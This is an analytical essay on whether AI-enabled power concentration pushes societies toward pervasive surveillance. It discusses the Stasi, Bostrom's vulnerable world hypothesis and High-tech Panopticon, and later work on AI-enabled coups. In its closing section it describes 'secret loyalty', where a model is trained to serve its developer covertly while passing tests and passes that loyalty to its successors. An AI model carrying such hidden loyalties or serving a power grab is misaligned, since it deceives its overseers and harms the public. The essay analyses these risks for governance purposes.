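# Does AI-Enabled Concentration of Power Push Societies Toward Pervasive Social Control?

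## What the question asks

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let a small number of people make the decisions that bind everyone else. Writers on AI governance disagree about what would follow. Some expect societies in which the authorities watch almost everything people do and can stop most of it. Others expect free institutions to adapt, and still others consider exaggerated fear of AI the larger threat to freedom. These writers disagree partly about facts, such as what AI can do and who owns it, but much of the dispute arises because they use the same words for different things.

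### The terms

Social control here means the ways a state or other organisation makes people act as it requires, including monitoring, penalties, exclusion and persuasion. A speeding ticket is an everyday example. Social scientists have used the term in very different ways. Garland's encyclopedia entry *Social Control* (2004) traces it from the American sociologist E. A. Ross, who asked in 1901 what holds an industrial society together once the natural bonds of small communities have gone, to historians of the 1970s, who used it to expose class interests behind social reform. Garland advises anyone who uses the term to define it. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *3.3 Social Control and Sanctions* counts avoiding an adult who belches loudly as social control. That is too broad for an argument about states and companies, because no organisation is behind the avoidance.

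*Technology and Social Control* (Marx, 2015) covers a narrower subject, the enforcement of rules by technical means, and draws a distinction that matters for AI. Some devices, such as red-light cameras, make it more likely that the police will catch an offender afterwards. Others remove the choice to offend, such as ignition locks that keep a car from starting if the driver fails a breath test. Marx, a sociologist, thinks that modern control has shifted from reacting to violations towards preventing them.

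Social control becomes pervasive when it covers nearly everyone and most of what they do, and when those who run it can act quickly on what they see. An exam hall is a small, harmless example, where invigilators watch every candidate the whole time and can stop a cheat within seconds. This is tolerable because it ends after three hours.

Power is concentrated when a few people can make the decisions that bind everyone else and little can check them. The chair of a residents' association who sets the charges, keeps the accounts and counts the votes has this kind of power over the neighbours, although they can still sue or move away. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, focuses on the most extreme case, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It reports that no country earns more than a quarter of global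 income and no company earns as much as 1%, so the world is a long way from that case.

A negative externality is a harm that one person's decision does to others. *Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund explainer (Helbling, 2017), uses pollution as the example. A factory owner weighs wages, materials and profit but not the neighbours' medical bills or the lost tourism, so the factory produces too much. The standard remedies are for the government to tax the polluter by the amount of the harm, or for the parties to bargain, which requires that property rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Both remedies assume that somebody can put a price on the harm and pay for it. An irreversible negative externality is one that nobody can undo or compensate afterwards, so the case for stopping people beforehand is strongest there. If smoke from a garden bonfire ruins a neighbour's washing,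 the person who lit it can pay for the washing, but nobody can compensate the neighbour if the fire spreads and kills them.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as taxing, policing and providing services. A passport office has this capacity if it delivers in a week, but not if applicants wait a year or pay a bribe. Capacity overlaps with control, because the register a state uses to pay pensions also lets it find people. But the two are different, since a capable state can leave its citizens largely alone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but that the contest is not always zero-sum and several parties can lose control at once.

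### How pervasive is pervasive?

"Pervasive" is a matter of degree, and it depends mostly on four things: how many people the control covers, how much of their conduct the controller sees, how fast the controller can act, and whether people can refuse or leave. A speed camera records only how people drive past it. Airport security searches people and can stop them immediately, but they can avoid it by not flying. East Germany monitored many parts of its citizens' lives and prevented most of them from leaving.

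| | People covered | Conduct seen | Speed of action | Refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | Drivers on one stretch of road | Speed and number plate | Days or weeks, by post | Easy: another road, or no car |
| Airport | Everyone who flies | Identity, baggage, movements in the building | Seconds or minutes, before boarding | Possible, at the price of not flying |
| East Germany | Nearly the whole population | Letters widely, telephone calls in part, much else through informers | Uneven | Only at the risk of prison or death |

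The airport ranks above the police state on speed, yet almost nobody calls it tyranny, presumably because it covers only a few hours of a traveller's life and the traveller can take the train instead. A single score would hide this difference. Control is pervasive only if it ranks high on people, conduct and speed together, and how heavily it then weighs on those who object depends on whether they can leave.

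East Germany is the comparison that writers on surveillance use most readily. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had a very large staff and even more informers. According to BStU, the German agency for the Stasi's records, this allowed the ministry to keep the whole of society under "total surveillance". That is close to true for letters. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, describes officers in postal uniforms who worked in concealed rooms at all 15 of the country's sorting offices and filtered all letters against set criteria. Telephone surveillance was less complete. Stasi-Mediathek also records that by the early 1980s the department that tapped telephones had taken on so much work against the West that it lacked the staff and equipment to carry out its domestic orders. In 1983 the ministry limited the department's task to wired telephone traffic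 inside the country. "Total" therefore describes how many people the Stasi could reach better than how much of their lives its officers saw.

The Stasi's extensive surveillance also did not make it quick to respond. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) finds that the Stasi did not adequately predict or suppress the uprising that ended the regime, partly because its officers shared the ruling party's ideological blind spots and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society. Faster reporting would not have corrected that distortion.

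East Germany's most extreme controls were on leaving the country. According to East Side Gallery's *Building and Expanding the Wall*, crossing the border without permission became a crime in 1957, punishable by up to three years in prison. When this failed to stop people, the government began building a wall in August 1961 to keep them in. According to the city of Berlin's page *Victims of the Wall*, well over 100,000 people tried to escape between August 1961 and 1988, and more than 600 died in the attempt.

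The measure of conduct should give some weight to conduct that people must assume somebody sees, even when nobody is looking. In 1791 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a plan for a prison, the Panopticon, in which blinds and lighting hid the inspectors from the inmates. Prisoners could never tell whether anyone was looking, so they had to behave as if someone always was. As Lyon explains in *The Electronic Eye*, a study of electronic surveillance, this uncertainty was what controlled them.

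Surveillance is also only part of the scale. Roger Clarke, a writer on data surveillance, quotes the sociologist James Rule's definition of surveillance as any systematic attention to whether people obey rules. That definition covers the people and the conduct, but it doesn't address whether anyone acts on the information or whether those affected can leave, so a country could collect far more data than East Germany did and control its people less.

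### Three causes, two orders

Arguments that AI will bring pervasive control tend to run three causes together.

AI supplies the means for pervasive social control. Rule thought that only limited surveillance capacity kept modern societies from becoming like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the Stasi's overstretched telephone department is an example of such a limit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Democracies may want this capability too. *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that Axios reported in March 2025. Officials intended to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism.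 This is evidence of what a democracy wanted to do with the technology, but it is little evidence of how well the software worked.

The dangers of AI give authorities a motive for surveillance, and would do so even if surveillance stayed expensive. Marx wrote in 2015 that the perception of catastrophic risk drives a search for definitive technical solutions, and one of his examples was terrorism. AI could add to these risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress will lower the skill and money needed to make a biological weapon, and notes that better surveillance could help authorities find bioterrorists as well as dissidents. Both uses require much the same equipment.

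Lastly, automation removes the people who used to restrain rulers, even without surveillance. Large projects have always needed many workers, and someone has had to persuade them that the project was at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that dictators likewise depend on supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can desert. If obedient AI systems did that work, dictators would no longer face the threat of desertion.

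Each cause can be present without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest. A court that forbids police to search phone records without a warrant limits the means, but does not reduce people's fear of an engineered disease. Protective equipment and early detection of new pathogens would weaken the motive, but would not help against a ruler with an automated army. There is plenty of evidence that surveillance has become cheap, but it does not settle whether governments will have reason to use it on everyone, or whether anyone could stop them.

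The causes can also combine in two orders. In one, power is concentrated first. A company or faction gains command of a huge AI workforce, uses it to take over or bypass existing institutions, and then watches the population to keep its power. In the other, danger comes first. A government fears that individuals will use AI to do something irreversible, so it builds a system to watch everyone, and those who run the system end up with power that nobody can check, though they may not have sought it when they started.

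Both stories contain a step that could fail. In the concentration-first story, rulers might gain power without using it to control people's daily lives. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that rulers who were certain of staying in power forever would lose their rational incentive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though it takes little comfort in this because spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. In the danger-first story, the last step could fail because courts, legislatures and voters might keep control of the people who carry out the surveillance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so a full account has to explain such steps: how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

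The expected order of concentration and danger matters most for deciding whether few or many people should have strong AI. Anyone who expects concentration first has a reason to spread the technology so that no group gets too far ahead, while expecting danger first is a reason to restrict it, since each additional holder might do something irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither spreading nor restricting it is automatically safe.

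### Who holds AI in late 2026

The strongest AI models are currently closed, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, as the strongest publicly available model on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer delay in the skills that matter for hacking. These figures all compare released models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead could be larger. Commercial use is more concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses'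 use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 count in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps without supervision. It reports that closed models handle tasks that would take a skilled person eight to twelve hours, and that open models reach that level about four months later. Twelve hours is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Fable models have since overtaken it, so that figure is probably too low for the best agents now.

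A lead of a few months leaves both orders possible. If progress were very fast, it might be enough for a company or government to do something decisive. It also means that a great many people may soon be able to do, on their own machines, whatever dangerous things the best models can do.

People hold four positions on these possibilities. The first, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, is that once technology lets individuals do irreversible harm, only control over nearly everyone can prevent a catastrophe. The second is that rulers who have AI to work, fight and administer for them will no longer need their people's cooperation, and so will have little reason to leave them free. The third draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society keep pace with each other.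 On this view, AI could push a country out of the corridor, but a country that strengthens both state and society can stay in it. The fourth is that exaggerated fear of AI is the danger, because frightened people will give governments powers of control that the technology would never have made necessary.

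## The case that irreversible harms require control over everyone

The first position starts from the ordinary economic idea that a society can usually let people do as they like and make them pay for any damage afterwards. A haulage firm that expects a court to charge it for a crash has a reason to service its brakes without being watched. This kind of control takes few resources and mostly leaves harmless people alone. The argument for watching everyone concerns the cases where it fails.

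### When payment comes too late

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when liability is good enough and when the authorities should set safety rules in advance. He compared the two on four points. Knowledge and administrative costs tend to favour liability, because people usually know more about the risks of their own activities than an official does, and courts are needed only when something goes wrong. The other two points favour regulation, because whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued.

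Legal liability deters people less when they can't pay for the harm they might cause, even if everyone is rational and the courts work perfectly. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot fully pay what they legally owe. Suppose a man with £50,000 stores fireworks in his garage, with a 1 in 100 chance each year of an explosion that does £10 million of damage. The expected damage is £100,000 a year. But he can't lose more than he has, so his own expected loss is only £500, and he will turn down a £1,000 sprinkler system that would remove the danger.

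A rule requiring sprinklers solves that problem if the regulator knows the garage needs them, but often it doesn't know. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) modeled both the regulator's ignorance and the culprit's inability to pay, and found that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together.

Irreversibility is a separate reason to act early. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty can lower the net benefits of an activity that does irreversible damage, and so justify restricting it. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 100 but flood a valley, which is worth 160 if it shelters a rare species and nothing if it doesn't. If the two are equally likely, the valley is worth 80 on average, so building now gains 20. But suppose a one-year survey could settle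 the matter, and the delay would reduce the dam's benefits by 10. Half the time, the survey finds no rare species and the dam goes ahead for a gain of 90. The other half, the dam isn't built and the gain is zero. Waiting therefore gains 45 on average, compared with 20 for building now.

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible. Money spent on a fishing fleet, for example, is hard to recover because the boats have few other uses. The cost of a surveillance system may also be irreversible.

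Nothing in the argument so far requires watching the population. A planning authority can stop a dam by refusing one permit, and a fire inspector can visit one garage. The argument changes with people whom no penalty can deter. Someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear a fine or a prison sentence, and after a large enough attack there may be no court left to impose either.

### The urn

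In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if technology put enormous harm within such people's reach. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign of careful policy.

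Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered how to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the government closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed staff would guess the reason. Foreign scientists would make the discovery on their own. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, and that the survivors would live with informers, frequent raids on their homes and perhaps execution on the spot for owning banned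 materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse altogether.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, but well short of extinction.

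The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and Bostrom defines it by three features. States can't monitor and stop people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for anyone to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. No institution can reliably get states to cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many respond to money, status and convenience, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so would seriously harm them.

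He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who does the damage.

| Type | Who does the damage | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few individuals or small groups with an easy, very destructive technology | Easy nukes | Preventive policing |
| 2a | States or other powerful actors with strong incentives to use destructive force | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
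| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation, with global governance to make every state adopt it |
| 0 | Well-meaning people who overlook a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever gets there first, if others don't rush in behind |

Watching individuals matters most for Type 1. A technology can qualify by being extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

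### Why Bostrom ends up with surveillance

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe in itself. He supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this only buys time if destruction remains easier than defense. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret. Restricting materials works for some threats, but not when the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die.

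He also considers making people less destructive, but estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, a thousand, or anything in between. If that number is about equally likely to fall within any of four tenfold ranges, halving the number of attackers is a shift of only 0.3 of one range on a logarithmic scale, which removes roughly 7% of the risk.

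The same reasoning counts against mediocre surveillance, though Bostrom doesn't say so. Police who stop half of all attackers achieve no more than a campaign that halves the number of attackers. To cross three of the four ranges, they would have to stop 999 in every 1,000.

The remaining option is extremely effective preventive policing, together with global governance strong enough to make every state adopt it. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country without adequate safeguards could undo everyone else's efforts. Bostrom says a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

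Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station looks at the feed and can question the wearer, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Privacy protections include automatic blurring of intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. He says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional. Unlike Bentham's panopticon, where prisoners had to assume that an inspector might be looking, this system monitors everyone continuously. On the scale used earlier for East Germany, it would rank at the top for people, conduct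 and speed, and nobody could leave.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't estimate what the system would cost in practice, and whether his threshold is right depends on how one measures GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8% of world GDP at purchasing power parity (around $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, but 1.2% at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). At market rates, the cost would have had to fall to about $114 per person to meet the 1% threshold.

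Market rates are probably the fairer measure for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, but growth and inflation have since closed the gap. With about 8.3 billion people and a world GDP near $120 trillion, $140 a head now comes to just under 1% of GDP at market rates and a little over half of 1% at purchasing power parity. The difference matters little, since governments already spend about 2% of world GDP on their armed forces. If the tags themselves ever become that cheap, cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using them.

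Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball is in sight might be too late, because a system like this would take many years to build and the warning could be very short. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next how anyone could use it to commit mass murder. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests designs that would require several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and says that whether this would work in practice needs further study.

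Critics often read this as a recommendation, and the name "freedom tag" probably encourages that reading. Bostrom says he is setting out one consideration in favour of stronger policing and global governance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the opposing arguments because he considers them well known, and he does not judge the overall balance. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

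### How many attacks would have to fail

Bostrom says the policing would have to be extremely reliable but gives no figure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten million people could carry out a devastating attack, that one in a million of them is willing, and that each willing person tries once a year and succeeds one time in ten. That makes ten attempts and one expected success a year, or 100 expected successes in a century.

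Suppose people want to keep the chance of even one success in a century below 10%. If N is the number of successes expected when no attempts are stopped, q is the share of attempts that the authorities stop, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−N(1 − q)). Keeping this under 10% requires N(1 − q) to be below about 0.105. If N is 100, the authorities must stop about 99.9% of attempts. Stopping 99% would leave a 63% chance of disaster.

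| People able to attack | Successes expected per century without interception | Share of attempts to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | None |

The bottom row matters most. If only ten thousand people can attack, the world meets the same target without intercepting any attempts. Cutting the number of capable people by a factor of a thousand reduces the risk as much as stopping 99.9% of attempts, and it requires far less surveillance. AI mainly affects the number in the first column, since it could give many more people the skills to do something terrible.

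The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the system wrongly flags one capable person in a thousand each year. It would then flag 10,000 innocent people for ten real plotters, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If the police jailed everyone the system flagged, they would lock up ten times that many, so much would depend on what happened to people after a false alarm.

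Even ten million people are only about one in 800 of the world's population. If the authorities could tell who was capable of an attack, for example because it required training in virology, they could leave everyone else alone. Bostrom mentions a version of this in a note, where only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags. Control over everyone makes sense only if almost anyone could be dangerous, or if the authorities can't tell who is.

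### Irreversibility is not enough

An irreversible harm justifies watching everyone only if at least four other things are true: many people can do the harm, some of them can't be deterred, there is little warning, and defences are weak. The examples so far show why irreversibility alone isn't enough. The flooded valley is gone forever, but only one developer wants to build the dam. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would be as irreversible as anything could be, but only a handful of laboratories could run it, and their staff presumably don't want to die.

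Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that even much worse global warming would not require the authorities to stop individual emissions in advance. Dangerous levels take time to build up, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few get away with it. The harm might still be irreversible, but it is slow and easy to see.

Defences may be the most overlooked condition. A virus that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and good masks, air filtration or fast vaccines might have the same effect. Bostrom allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. But part of his conclusion follows from his definitions. He defines a black ball as something that ordinary precautions fail to stop, so only extraordinary ones could stop it. It is an open question whether any real technology fits that definition.

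Some of Bostrom's critics draw the opposite conclusion, that the world should invent faster. They argue that if every dangerous technology has a possible defense, faster progress will produce that defense sooner. This seems too optimistic, because a defense also has to be deployed after it is invented. An attacker has to release a virus only once, in one city, while the vaccine has to reach billions of people. But the critics are right that a government that restricts research too broadly will delay some defenses as well as weapons.

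### Do recipes for ruin exist?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) frames the question around "recipes for ruin", simple, easily executed instructions that would do catastrophic damage and be nearly impossible to govern. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people in science and technology take the friendly view for granted.

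Nielsen thinks the world's survival so far is evidence that it is hard to ruin by accident, but not that it is hard to ruin by design. In billions of years, nature has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of molecules, more or less at random, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen and a spark and set the whole surface alight. Nielsen did only rough checks on the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for a very long time without anyone suspecting it.

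It doesn't show that Earth is such a world, and Nielsen doubts that any ordinary test could settle the matter, since the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies. He suspects that people judge it by intuitions from their training, because physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly haven't. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) offers an informed guess that under existing institutions someone is likely to find recipes for ruin one day, and that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would probably bring that day much closer. He also thinks that some recipes may be "dominant", or extremely hard to defend against whatever else a society has invented.

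Nielsen suspects that there are ways out other than the Panopticon, though he doesn't yet say which is the most promising. He also asks whether anyone could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He has some hope because Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German citizen, yet companies like it seem to have done relatively little harm with that knowledge. The comparison is limited because Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can buy a different phone. A system that had to stop 99.9% of attacks would need powers of arrest and couldn't let anyone opt out. Still, Nielsen is right that past surveillance agencies mostly worked with little outside oversight and no competition, so there may be better designs that nobody has tried.

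### Who would want to do it?

The most natural objection to the argument is that hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. Bostrom agrees, but replies that even those few are too many. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to do it and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He doesn't derive this figure from data, but he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

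The one-in-a-million figure is open to challenge. People who want to destroy the world probably tend to lack the patience, money and trustworthy friends that a difficult attack requires. Much worse attacks than terrorists usually carry out already seem possible, yet they keep not happening. Perhaps they are harder than they look, the people who want to carry them out are not very competent, or police work is better than its reputation. Nielsen also notes that violence between individuals has fallen over the past four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power. These points should lower one's estimate for attacks that take skill, but they are much less comforting about the easy nukes case, where an attacker needs no skill or friends.

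In the illustrative calculation, if only one capable person in a hundred million were willing to make an attempt, the authorities would have to stop 90% of attempts instead of 99.9%. That is still demanding, but ordinary policing and reasonable safeguards together might achieve it. Nobody has measured the willing fraction well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

The fraction may also depend on how people live. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who makes up the apocalyptic residual, and warns against treating it as a fixed list. He thinks totalitarianism creates many of its members. The effect is named after a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković fears a vicious circle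 in which surveillance radicalises more people, who then become the reason for more surveillance.

A novel isn't evidence, and although Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism, he doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. It wouldn't have to be very large to matter. Suppose that living under the Panopticon made people ten times as likely to want an attack, so that one capable person in 100,000 was willing. The expected number of successful attacks would rise to 1,000 a century if none were stopped, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would let one through on average. The chance of disaster would be 63% again, and the authorities would now have to stop 99.99%. But the system would still be far better than nothing, so the vicious circle is more an objection to relying on surveillance than a proof that it backfires.

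Ćirković offers two proposals, which he describes as additions to Bostrom's: reducing radicalisation and the appeal of totalitarian movements, and mapping the possible technologies in advance so that researchers can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the mapping to the work of a car mechanic, who understands the whole car well enough to find the fault without replacing every part. Mapping is sensible for technologies that need large laboratories. For easy ones it runs into Szilard's problem, because the apocalyptic residual could also use the map to find the black balls. Ćirković concedes that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

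### When permanent tyranny is the greater risk

The most serious objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that control over the whole world could also be irreversible. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A world state would have no neighbours, which today can shelter exiles from a badly governed country and show that life could be better.

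Critics add that a government can have the power to prevent a catastrophe but little interest in doing so. Existing states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, though they have the power to stop. A world state whose task was to prevent disasters would first have to stay in office, which would give it a reason to treat opponents as threats and to suppress inventions that might shift the balance of power. It would probably also keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that, after nuclear disarmament, a global institution might retain an arsenal in case anyone tried to rearm. The objection doesn't depend on whether AI would make such a regime harder to remove, which the next section discusses.

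The dam example now supports both waiting and acting. Building a worldwide surveillance system is an irreversible decision under uncertainty, so there is value in waiting to learn whether black balls exist. But a catastrophe is irreversible too, and waiting might allow it to happen. The better choice therefore depends largely on how much warning there would be. Waiting is better if near misses, or early versions that only experts can use, reveal dangerous technologies years ahead, but not if the warning is only a few days.

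The comparison can be put as a condition. Let a be the amount by which the system lowers the chance of catastrophe, and b the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. Leaving aside its everyday costs and benefits, the system does more harm than good if

b × (badness of permanent tyranny) > a × (badness of the catastrophe).

Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a black ball turns up this century, that it would almost certainly cause a catastrophe without the system, and that the system would prevent nine in ten such catastrophes. Then a, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, is 9 percentage points. If the system adds 3 points to the chance of permanent tyranny, it does more expected harm than good whenever permanent tyranny is more than three times as bad as the catastrophe.

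Whether permanent tyranny would be three times as bad as the catastrophe depends heavily on the catastrophe. At the bottom of Bostrom's range, 15% of humanity dies. That would be worse than anything in modern history, but the survivors could rebuild, while permanent tyranny would harm every later generation, so a factor of three seems easy to reach. If the catastrophe is extinction, it is hard to see how tyranny could be three times as bad, unless life under it would be worse than no life at all. The case for the Panopticon is therefore much stronger against extinction than against the level of devastation in Bostrom's definition. The exception is a weapon that anyone can use again and again, as in the easy nukes world, because the survivors wouldn't get the chance to rebuild.

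It is also easy to underestimate b, because the system has to stay in decent hands every year that it exists. Even a 0.1% chance of capture each year adds up to 9.5% over a century, which would already exceed a in the example. Switching the system off once good defences exist would limit this risk, but Bostrom quotes a warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle, and the people running it would be best placed to prevent its removal.

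He answers that b might be negative. After the first attack, frightened governments may build a surveillance system anyway, hastily and with few safeguards, and a careful system begun in calmer times could forestall that. This is a good argument if the careful system would keep its safeguards through the crisis it was built for. If the same frightened governments could simply remove them, they would have an unrestricted surveillance system immediately, instead of having to spend years building one.

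## The case that rulers with AI will no longer depend on their people

The second position starts from rulers' need for people to pay taxes, fight and run government offices. Those people can bargain, strike or refuse. If AI did their work, a ruler who wanted to control them would meet much less resistance. A government can tighten its control even if it does not fear that one person will destroy a city.

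### How refusal restrains rulers

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, an official, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and workers across Germany went on strike. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his soldiers. If software had run the ministries, the trains and the bank, and whoever held the passwords had controlled it, the coup might have succeeded.

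*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) looks at what citizens contribute to the state and how AI might replace it. Citizens pay taxes, so a government that wants revenue has to keep them productive. They staff the army and the police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They also write, interpret and enforce the law, with some discretion at every step. Elections are a more visible check, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service.

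Dependence limits how badly a ruler can treat everyone at once, and it makes seizing power risky because so many people have to cooperate. But it has never guaranteed freedom. Slave owners depended on slaves, and the Soviet Union needed its workers even as it imprisoned millions of them.

Suppose a coup fails if any one of its key participants refuses or informs on the others, and each has a 99% chance of complying. A coup that needs 500 such people has less than a 1% chance of success, while one that needs only 20 has an 82% chance. Real conspirators watch each other and don't decide independently, so the true difference is probably smaller, but replacing most of the participants with obedient machines would still help the plotters.

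### A sudden seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors. The first is that leaders could deploy AI workers and soldiers loyal to them personally. The second is secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to serve the developer's interests while behaving normally in tests. If that model helps build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them, and eventually to systems that an army buys without knowing about it. The third is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have far better AI than anyone else for a time, and could use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons.

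These risks call for different precautions. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would deal with open loyalty to a president, but finding a hidden loyalty to the manufacturer would take outside auditors with access to the model and its training. Neither the rule nor the audits would help if one group had a large enough lead in AI, which is a reason to give several branches of government access to the strongest systems.

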